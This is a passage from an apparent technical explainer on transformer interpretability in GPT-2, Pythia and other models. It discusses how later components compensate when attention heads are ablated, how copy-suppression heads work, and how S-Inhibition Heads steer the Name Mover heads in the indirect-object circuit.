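The Name Movers probably affect later heads through those heads' queries. The Name Movers write the name at the final position. A later head that reads from "Mary" takes its keys and values from Mary's position, which that output never reaches, so the output can affect this reading only through the head's query. The weights fit this explanation. Across ten later heads, the more closely a head's query weights aligned with the Name Movers' output, the larger its response tended to be (rank correlation 0.82). Ahmad and colleagues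 found no such relationship for keys or values.

### Measuring self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it on the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the ablated head's direct effect)

If no later component responded, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it removes all of that but lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. To find out where the 0.3 came from, a researcher compares two runs:

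1. Run the model normally and record the direct effect of every component, using that run's normalisation factor σ.
2. Ablate the head, let everything after it respond, and record the direct effects again with the same σ.
3. Subtract the first set of direct effects from the second. Each difference is one component's share of the repair.
4. Attribute whatever remains to the change in the final normalisation.

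In the example, a later head's direct effect might rise from 0.05 to 0.15, and an MLP's from −0.30 to −0.25. Together these increases account for 0.15, and normalisation accounts for the remaining 0.15.

If a head with a positive direct effect has negative self-repair, removing it has made later components perform worse because they relied on it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and do not count it as repair. Their measure captures only the repair of direct effects, so it is of little use for heads that affect the answer mainly through other heads.

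### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison for whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the logit of the model's preferred answer much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of lost ones. Later MLPs, which normally lowered that logit, lowered it less.

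Erasure and backup both hide the effect of an ablation, but they imply different things about the unaltered model. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x is the component, u is its normal value and f is the response of later components. With erasure, f = −x, so y is zero whether or not x is present. With a backup, f is zero when x has its normal value and u when x is missing, so y is always u. In the unaltered model, the backed-up component therefore supplies the whole output, while the erased one makes no net contribution.

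They then ablated every layer on 1,209 factual prompts. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs that erased less, and other attention layers contributed little.

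### Individual heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues suspected that whole layers were too coarse a unit. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on ordinary text in GPT-2 models, Llama-7B and Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters that they tested on a million tokens. For many heads in the later layers of all these models, removing the head changed the logit by less than the head's direct effect. On average, the rest of the model made up for only part of the lost effect.

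Two heads in Pythia-410M show clear self-repair on average, but the amount varies widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeds the head's direct effect, so the model predicts better without the head. Another head in the same model has a substantial direct effect, but it isn't clearly related to the effect of ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple rules.

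Part of the repair comes from a small number of neurons in the last MLP. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. These neurons usually lower the correct token's logit in the normal run and lower it less after the ablation. Different neurons contribute on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

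These figures may exaggerate how concentrated the repair is, because Rushing and Nanda picked the strongest neurons separately for each token. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so the few strongest can add up to more than the total.

### Repair by layer normalisation

Some self-repair happens without any response from later heads or MLPs. The normalisation factor σ is proportional to the length of the final residual stream. A head that raises the correct token's logit often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the residual stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, σ′, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that:

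change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 above the average logit, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without normalisation, it would have changed by −0.5. The 2% change in σ offsets 0.19, or 38%, of the direct effect because it rescales the entire logit, not just the head's part of it.

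Rushing and Nanda measured σ for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. σ fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Pythia runs the attention and MLP in each layer in parallel, so after a last-layer head is ablated, only the normalisation could have changed in response.

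They estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across models and many layers. They call this figure directional rather than precise. It covers only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because dividing by small direct effects otherwise produced extreme values. They note that the 30% average could partly reflect normalisation repairing more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

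The figure is also a share of the direct effect, although parts of the paper describe it as a share of self-repair. In the earlier example, normalisation repaired 0.15, which is 30% of the head's direct effect of 0.5 but half of the total self-repair of 0.3.

A researcher can prevent this kind of repair by holding σ at its normal value during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest. If the ablation effect then grows to match the direct effect, no later head or MLP took over.

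### Why self-repair occurs

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, causes self-repair. McGrath and colleagues consider this hypothesis disproved, because their Chinchilla model self-repairs even though it was trained without any dropout. Their result rules out dropout as a necessary cause, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead, without having tested it, that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor models that still work without it.

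Rushing and Nanda favour what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft prediction, and each layer updates it in a way that tends to reduce its error. Several heads can do the same job. The earliest one usually does it, which removes the signal that would activate the later ones. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head does the job instead.

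Two observations about GPT-2 small support this hypothesis. The Backup Heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, even without ablation. They also start moving names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, although this amounts to zero-ablating every component in between. But Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that other components don't seem to compensate when induction heads or previous-token heads are ablated, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

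Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components are already active in the unaltered model. They tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They gradually varied the signal from these neurons and measured 81 later components, of which 52 reliably contributed more as the signal weakened. The contributions changed smoothly from the start, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then jump.

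A neuron that lowers the correct answer's score less than usual can look like it is repairing the loss, as one later neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B shows. According to the fitted line, it lowers the score by 1.06 on true statements in the normal run, but by only 0.33 when the main neurons carry no signal. This change reduces the loss by 0.73, even though the neuron lowers the correct answer's score in both cases.

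This is good evidence that the tested components don't have a backup mechanism that switches on only when another component fails, but it doesn't show that all self-repair comes from components opposing the answer less. A head whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when another head weakens would also fit the pattern, although it never pushed against the answer. The components were also chosen by which true-or-false words they promote or suppress, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

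Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 30%, because they moved neuron activations between values from two real prompts, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way an ablation does.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied unablated runs and found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. An ablation in such a model would therefore also remove some of the correction.

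This cannot explain the Backup Heads, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2. They suggest it may be absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models because those models were designed with dropout. If so, dropout suppresses one form of compensation, whereas Wang and colleagues expected it to cause compensation.

It is also uncertain what triggers a backup. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one by one from Pythia-410M. The backup response grew as more heads were removed. The paper then left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct contribution to the inputs of selected backup heads. The backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly. Losing that direct input alone therefore does not trigger these backups, so their response must depend on other changes caused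 by removing the retrieval heads entirely.

### What a small ablation effect shows

Heads with different roles can produce the same ablation result. In an invented example with three such heads, ablating any one of them lowers the logit difference by 0.1.

| Head | Its direct effect | Later components, before ablation | Later components, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes little | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
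| Has a backup | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Is mostly erased | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0 |

The ablation effect accurately measures the role of the head that writes little. It also fairly summarizes the erased head's net contribution, although it hides how much that head writes. It is misleading for the head with a backup, which supplies a full point of the logit difference in the unaltered model. The direct effects of later components in the normal run distinguish the last two cases. If those components already push against the answer and merely stop when the head is ablated, the head was partly erased, but if they start near zero and become positive, they have taken over. Both happen with the Name Movers, since some Backup Heads contribute more and head 10.7 stops opposing the answer.

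A small ablation effect shows that, on the inputs tested and with the substitute used, the model can give nearly the same answer without the head's normal output. That is useful to someone who wants to delete the head. But it does not show that the head contributes little when present, or that its backups produce the answer in a normal run.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding which heads matter for a task. A few heads are usually far more important than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. But repair can be nearly complete on a narrow task. On IOI, a researcher who looked only at the 5% drop could easily miss the Name Movers. An average effect near zero can also hide tokens where the ablation does serious damage and others where it helps, so the spread across examples matters as much as the mean.

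## A head that attends to the predicted word and lowers its score

In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the correct name in IOI sentences, as the Name Movers do, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them Negative Name Mover Heads. When they path-patched each head's direct route to the logits, the logit difference rose, so the model preferred the correct name more strongly without the head's usual contribution. They also repeated the copy-score test with the sign of each head's OV matrix reversed. The input name then ranked among the five highest logits 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

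DLA and patching show that head 10.7 is not a Name Mover, although its attention pattern looks like that of one. On IOI alone, these methods suggest that the head simply makes the model worse. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) studied the head on ordinary text and found that it improves the model's predictions on average.

### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues explain the head by a mechanism with three steps, which they illustrate with the text "All's fair in love and".

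1. Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text. Here, they predict that "love" will come next.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes against the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers its logit. The correct word, "war", becomes more probable.

On IOI, the Name Movers write "Mary" at the final position. Head 10.7 then attends back to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. To test whether this attention depends on the Name Movers, McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Mover output that the two negative heads receive with output from sentences with random names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with average gaps of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

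The same mechanism explains anti-induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again, and an anti-induction head responds to that prediction by lowering B's logit. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families by how strongly they write against the correct token, both on IOI and on repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads that wrote against it on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 scored highest on both. Some heads in other models wrote against the correct token on only one of the tasks.

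### Evidence from the weights

Two tests use the head's weights alone, and the first examines the OV circuit. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what head 10.7 would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the rate expected by chance is about 0.02%. Many of the exceptions were function words like "of" and "the".

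The result largely holds on real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. Sometimes the head suppressed a related form most, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons".

In the second test, of the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the residual stream contained only a prediction of that token. They compared this query with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the best match was the key for the same token, as when a prediction of "love" matches "love" better than any other token.

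The head responds more specifically to a prediction of a token than to the token's presence at the current position. When McDougall and colleagues used the model's representation of an input token as the query, the diagonal entries ranked much lower. This check matters because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might have just been matching similar vectors.

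Both tests are idealised, because the residual stream in a real run contains much more than one token. On real text, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's key input that represents the token itself. For the tokens the head attended to most, attention fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

### How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains

To find out how much the mechanism explains, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything else the head does. It has two parts:

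- **OV part:** From each token the head reads, keep only the component of its output that points against that same token's unembedding vector.
- **QK part:** Keep the contributions of the 5% of tokens in the text that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and mean-ablate the rest.

They compared the result with mean-ablating the head's direct effect entirely. For each ablation, they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the ablation. This is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Averaged over text similar to GPT-2's training data:

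effect explained = 1 − (KL after the copy-suppression ablation) / (KL after mean ablation) = 76.9%

The OV part alone preserved 81.1%, and the QK part alone preserved 95.2%. On the 1% of tokens where removing the head changed the predictions most, the full ablation preserved 88.1%.

The 76.9% is a share of KL divergence, not the share of tokens on which the head performs copy suppression. It is less impressive than it sounds, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. A remaining divergence of 23.1% corresponds to a change in the logits about √0.231 ≈ 0.48 times as large as the change from removing the head. The ablation preserves only 45% of the effect when measured by the absolute change in loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token), and 82% when measured by the net change, where increases and decreases cancel. McDougall and colleagues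 attribute the 45% to the many cases where the head is not very useful, but the difference in scale probably contributes as well.

The two parts of the ablation also preserve more than half of the KL effect for many other late heads, although the percentage is lower for each of them than for head 10.7.

The ablation is also a weak test of how the head finds its target, since it leaves the attention weights on the selected tokens unchanged. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along its unembedding vector. This preserved 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for each token raised it to 61%. The evidence that head 10.7 suppresses the words it attends to is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it selects them.

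### Ordinary text and calibration

On ordinary text, mean-ablating head 10.7's direct path to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, while ablating its indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. DLA is therefore a good guide to this head's average effect. About half of the indirect increase comes from head 11.10, which suppresses the predicted word more strongly when head 10.7's output is removed from its input.

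Half of the head's total reduction in loss came from the 5% of tokens where it helped most. McDougall and colleagues sampled from these tokens and found that 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" continues with "passwords". Earlier components wrongly predict another "Adobe", and the head lowers that word's logit.

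The head worsens predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves. An invented example shows how it can still improve predictions on average. Suppose the model gives a copied word a probability of 0.9, and the head lowers the word's logit by 1, which reduces the probability to 0.77. If the word is right, the loss rises by 0.16. If it is wrong, the actual next word becomes 2.3 times as probable and the loss falls by 0.84. The head therefore lowers the average loss whenever such predictions are right less than 84% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the head raises the loss in most cases but still lowers the average loss by 0.14.

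Head 10.7 also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads make GPT-2 small's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, whereas head 10.7 spreads them out and reduces overconfidence more than any other head. They also write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident, so they probably reversed the direction in that statement.

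### Why the head can look helpful or harmful

The head looks harmful on IOI because the word it suppresses there is always correct. In the invented example, suppressing a correct word would raise the loss every time. On ordinary text, copied words are often wrong, and suppressing them helps. KL divergence measures how much the head changes the predictions but not whether it improves them, because, unlike a change in the logit difference, it is never negative.

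The sign of the effect can change between models on the same task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that copy-suppression heads in the Pythia models help on IOI. When these heads act, the model already strongly predicts both names, and the heads lower the score of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer.

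In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) selected the head in each of three Pythia models whose mean ablation reduced the logit difference most. They measured that head's attention to the second "John" and its direct effect on that name.

| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John" | Direct output against "John" | Fall in logit difference when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
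| Pythia-160M | 8.9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 12.12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | 11.0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

These heads and head 10.7 in GPT-2 small all lower the score of a name they attend to, but an automated search for heads that raise the logit difference would find the others and miss 10.7. The table is consistent with copy suppression but doesn't prove it, because a head could attend to "John" for another reason, such as the name being repeated.

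### The negative heads' share of self-repair

To measure how much of the self-repair on IOI comes from the negative heads having less to suppress, McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Movers and compared every later component's contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y):

share of component c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the net change. The change is net because some components may contribute less after the ablation. This figure applies to one task in one model.

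When the Name Movers write "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and lower its logit, while the Backup Heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Removing the Name Movers reverses both responses, and both reversals raise the logit difference.

The weights show the same contrast. McDougall and colleagues took 141 names and calculated how well the output of heads 9.6 and 9.9 for each name matches later heads' keys for all 141. In both negative heads, the copied name's median rank was first. In the Backup Heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2, it ranked between 136th and last.

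Most of the Backup Heads' contributions hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed the predicted word's unembedding direction, "Mary", from the edited signal reaching these heads' queries. If that direction controlled the heads' responses, removing it should have largely stopped them. Backup Heads therefore appear to respond mainly to something else in the Name Movers' output.

The output direction for "Mary" explains part of the negative heads' response. Adding it to their queries increased their attention to "Mary". But when McDougall and colleagues split the signal that makes head 10.7 prefer "Mary" to "John", the part perpendicular to this direction mattered slightly more than the part along it. They do not know what the perpendicular part represents. The account in which the head detects a word through the word's output direction is therefore incomplete, even for the head they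 based it on.

### Why such heads might form

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge" and so avoid large losses when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues consider this explanation and two others.

According to the hedging theory, training produces these heads because they reduce overconfidence. Once a prediction is nearly certain, raising its logit further lowers the loss only slightly if the prediction is right, but increases it a lot if the prediction is wrong. The calibration results fit this theory, but McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration could be a side effect, because almost any head that lowers the scores of strongly predicted words would make predictions less concentrated.

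The second theory is that early heads learn to copy words too readily, since a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and negative heads form to correct this copying. The third applies to models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, where the current token's vector raises its own logit and a negative head could cancel this effect. But McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of the same work, report weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Shared matrices may therefore strengthen these heads but aren't necessary for them. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary either.

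McDougall and colleagues proposed testing the second theory by checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying heads. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads and Name Movers emerge over the same broad period of training. Dahiya and Blondin looked more closely and found that copying comes first. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M scored the correct name higher than the other name in only 31.7% of IOI sentences, less often than random guessing would.

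Several heads were already copying the repeated name by then. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name these heads read at the first "John", the heads' output changed to match the new name.

Head 8.9, the later suppressor, gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at that stage. That share rose to 85% over the next 1,000 steps, as the model began to recover. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

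This order fits the theory that suppression corrects naive copying, but it also fits the hedging theory, because copying heads could create the overconfidence that suppression reduces. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.

Negative heads do not always reduce a model's confidence. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers, which are much simpler than GPT-2, to sort lists of numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, one head learned to copy numbers and another learned to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to. The second head increased the model's confidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that copy suppression calibrates copying by reducing confidence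 when accuracy is low and increasing it when accuracy is high. But the two heads are in the same layer, so the second cannot use the first one's prediction as input. Like head 10.7 in GPT-2, it performs the third step of copy suppression, but it does not perform the second step, so the comparison with GPT-2 is weak.

### Negative heads in larger models

The evidence is weaker for larger models. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two of the three heads that write most strongly against the correct name on IOI. McDougall and colleagues also found copy-suppression heads in Pythia models of up to about 7 billion parameters and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. The Llama heads had much smaller direct effects, perhaps because larger models spread the behaviour over more heads. On IOI, the Llama models had no clear division between positive and negative heads, so the GPT-2 account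 of that task probably does not apply to them.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies a head, 31.13, in a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The head's output shifts against the original answer, such as "Red", when the prompt contains a negation. Restoring only the part of the head's output that comes from the answer tokens raised the original answer's log probability by 0.129 and lowered the alternative's by 0.028. Like a copy suppression head, this head lowers the score of a word it reads, but here the negation gives the model a reason to reject that word. To show that this is copy suppression, a researcher would have to change how strongly earlier layers predict the answer, without changing the prompt, and check that the head's attention to the answer changes too.

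## Heads that act by steering other heads

Four heads in GPT-2 small, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, write little that directly favours either name in an IOI sentence, but the model can hardly choose between the names without them. Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". Their attention pattern is clear, with an average weight of 0.51 from the final token to the second "John". None of them stood out when Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct route to the logits, so DLA would rank them low.

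These heads have a large total effect. Wang and colleagues tested their account of IOI by keeping its 26 heads and mean-ablating all the others, which left an average logit difference of about 3.1. When they also removed the four S-Inhibition Heads, the difference fell to 0.24. When they instead removed the three Name Movers, which copy "Mary" to the output, it fell only to 2.11. The Name Movers have the largest direct effects, but in this reduced model they matter less than the S-Inhibition Heads, which contribute little directly.

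S-Inhibition Heads use Q-composition to change where the Name Movers attend. Their output at the final token becomes part of the Name Movers' queries.

### How path patching finds them

A Name Mover has to attend to "Mary" more than to the first "John". Its keys at those two positions cannot contain the information that "John" is repeated, because GPT-2 computes them without access to later tokens. Its values seem to hold little more than the names it copies. The remaining route for this information is the query, which the head computes at the final token, after both occurrences of "John".

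Wang and colleagues therefore used the Name Movers' queries as the receiver in path patching. Patching each of four heads through this route significantly reduced the logit difference. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which confirmed that the four heads act through this route by changing where the Name Movers attend.

The mathematics shows why DLA misses this. A head's attention score for position j is the dot product of its query and the key kⱼ, up to a constant factor. If an earlier head writes o at the final position, and normalisation is ignored, the score changes by:

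change in score for position j = (W_Q o) · kⱼ

Here W_Q is the matrix that produces the later head's queries. An output that makes this number negative for "John" lowers the attention on that token, and softmax redistributes the weight to other tokens, including "Mary". DLA doesn't include this change in attention, so the earlier head's DLA can be zero even when the change is large.

The effects of the four S-Inhibition Heads are not additive. With only one of them left in the reduced model, the logit difference was between 0.43 (head 7.3) and 1.01 (head 8.10). The four individual increases over the baseline of 0.24 sum to 2.26, but together the heads raise the logit difference by about 2.9. The measured importance of any one head therefore depends on which of the others are present.

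### Separating the position signal from the token signal

S-Inhibition Heads could steer the Name Movers with either a token signal or a position signal. A token signal would identify the name to avoid, "John", wherever it occurs, while a position signal would identify the position of the first "John" as the one to avoid, whatever name is there. On an ordinary IOI sentence, both signals would lead the Name Movers to "Mary".

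Wang and colleagues separated the two with altered sentences:

- Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but its first mention is now where "Mary" used to be, so only the position signal is inverted.
- Making Mary the giver, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", inverts both signals.
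- Using random names in the same arrangement, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", preserves the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant.

Combining these changes produced six sets of sentences. Wang and colleagues recorded the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs on each set, inserted them into runs on the original sentences and let all later components respond. They chose activation patching because path patching would have frozen the backup and negative heads, removing their reactions to one another. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

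| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while inverting the token signal lowers it by about 2. When the two conflict, the position signal outweighs the token signal. With both inverted, the Name Movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, and the logit difference favors the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally favors the right one.

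Wang and colleagues summarise the table with a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. The average error is about 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average, so a small part of the preference for "Mary" probably doesn't depend on either signal.

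It is less clear what the position signal encodes. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with longer openings, which moved both mentions of "John" by the same amount. The logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal doesn't depend on absolute position. They expect it mostly encodes the distance between the two mentions. But a longer opening changes neither that distance nor the order of the names, so the signal could instead encode whether the repeated name came first or second.

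### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John", but their output depends on where the first "John" is. Earlier heads must therefore have written that information at the second "John". Wang and colleagues looked for these heads with path patching, this time using the S-Inhibition Heads' values as the receiver, and found four with a significant effect.

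Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues call them Duplicate Token Heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", which is "went" in the example sentence. Induction heads attend this way, so Wang and colleagues also patched routes into these two heads' keys at "went" and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token.

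The table shows how the groups relate to each other. Its last column gives the reduced model's logit difference after each group is removed. The removed duplicate-token group includes one further head with a less distinct pattern, and the removed induction group includes two.

| Group | Attends from | Attends to | Later use of its output | Logit difference without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads | 1.31 |
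| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | 0.60 |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | 0.97 |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Queries of the Name Movers | 0.24 |

The first three groups write at earlier positions, so they have no direct effect on the answer, but removing any one of them cuts the reduced model's logit difference by more than half.

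To check that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal, Wang and colleagues patched in those heads' outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in different positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its positions had less than 8% of that effect. The S-Inhibition Heads presumably get the token signal directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

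### Induction heads with a different job

The usual description of an induction head would be wrong for heads 5.5 and 6.9 on this task. Continuing the repeated sequence would mean predicting "went" after the second "John", which would not help to choose between "Mary" and "John" several words later. The S-Inhibition Heads instead use information about where the first "John" was.

The heads are still induction heads by the standard test. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Both heads were among the five that attended most to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, and both raised the logit of the correct next token. This test shows what the heads can do on repeated text, but not which part of their output a later head uses on IOI. A researcher who named the heads from their attention pattern would therefore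 misidentify their role in this task, even though the name would describe the pattern correctly.

The same random sequences supported the other labels. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token. But head 0.10 did not show up as a duplicate-token head on this test. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token and looks back to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name, a pattern that random tokens would rarely reveal.

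Wang and colleagues did not establish how the position information gets into the output of these heads. They say they lacked time to check whether the Duplicate Token Heads' OV circuits copy positional embeddings, the vectors GPT-2 adds to tokens to mark their place in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives some independent reason to expect this. It reports evidence of a mechanism in GPT-2 in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of a token and copies that copy's positional embedding to the current position. An induction head then shifts that position forward by one through Q-composition and attends to the next token.

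The first step of that mechanism matches what Wang and colleagues think the Duplicate Token Heads do. The second step doesn't seem to happen on IOI, since path patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect. So the comparison makes it more plausible that heads pass positions to each other, but it doesn't show how heads 5.5 and 6.9 do it.

A head can also help through one route and do harm through another. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 raise the logit difference through the S-Inhibition Heads' values but appear to lower it through those heads' keys. Ablating either head measures only the net effect, and DLA shows neither route. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also help through the keys, and may do so by strengthening the position signal. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the S-Inhibition Heads' attention patterns, so their account explains what these heads pass on better than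 why they attend to the second "John".

### Sentences in which both names occur twice

If the model worked only by avoiding repeated names, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an unrelated sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives her something. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the wrong name had the higher logit in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop.

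An informal test from 2026 found a much smaller effect when the second "Mary" was part of a place name. It used 128 matched pairs of texts, comparing ones like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with the same texts about "Cedar Park". The duplicate-token heads attended from the second "Mary" to the first with an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57, compared with almost zero from "Cedar". But the share of texts in which the model preferred "Mary" to "John" fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one text.

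Accuracy is a coarse measure because a logit difference can shrink a lot without changing sign. But in this test, the logit difference also fell by only 0.23 on average, a tenth of the drop that Wang and colleagues measured. The change varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84.

The S-Inhibition Heads may explain why the results differ. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, these heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". In the park sentences, they mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two of them shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary". A duplicate-token head writes its signal at the position of the repeated name, and the signal can reach the Name Movers by this route only if an S-Inhibition Head reads from that position. If this explanation is right, the duplicate-token heads can respond strongly without affecting the answer.

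Both results are consistent with the route Wang and colleagues found, but they count against the simpler rule that the model drops every repeated name. They don't prove the explanation, because neither test intervened on the S-Inhibition Heads. A researcher could force those heads to attend to "Mary" in "Mary Park" and check whether the logit difference falls as far as in the other sentences. If it doesn't, the signal at that position must differ in some other way, perhaps because the model represents the name as part of a place.

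### What freezing attention patterns hides

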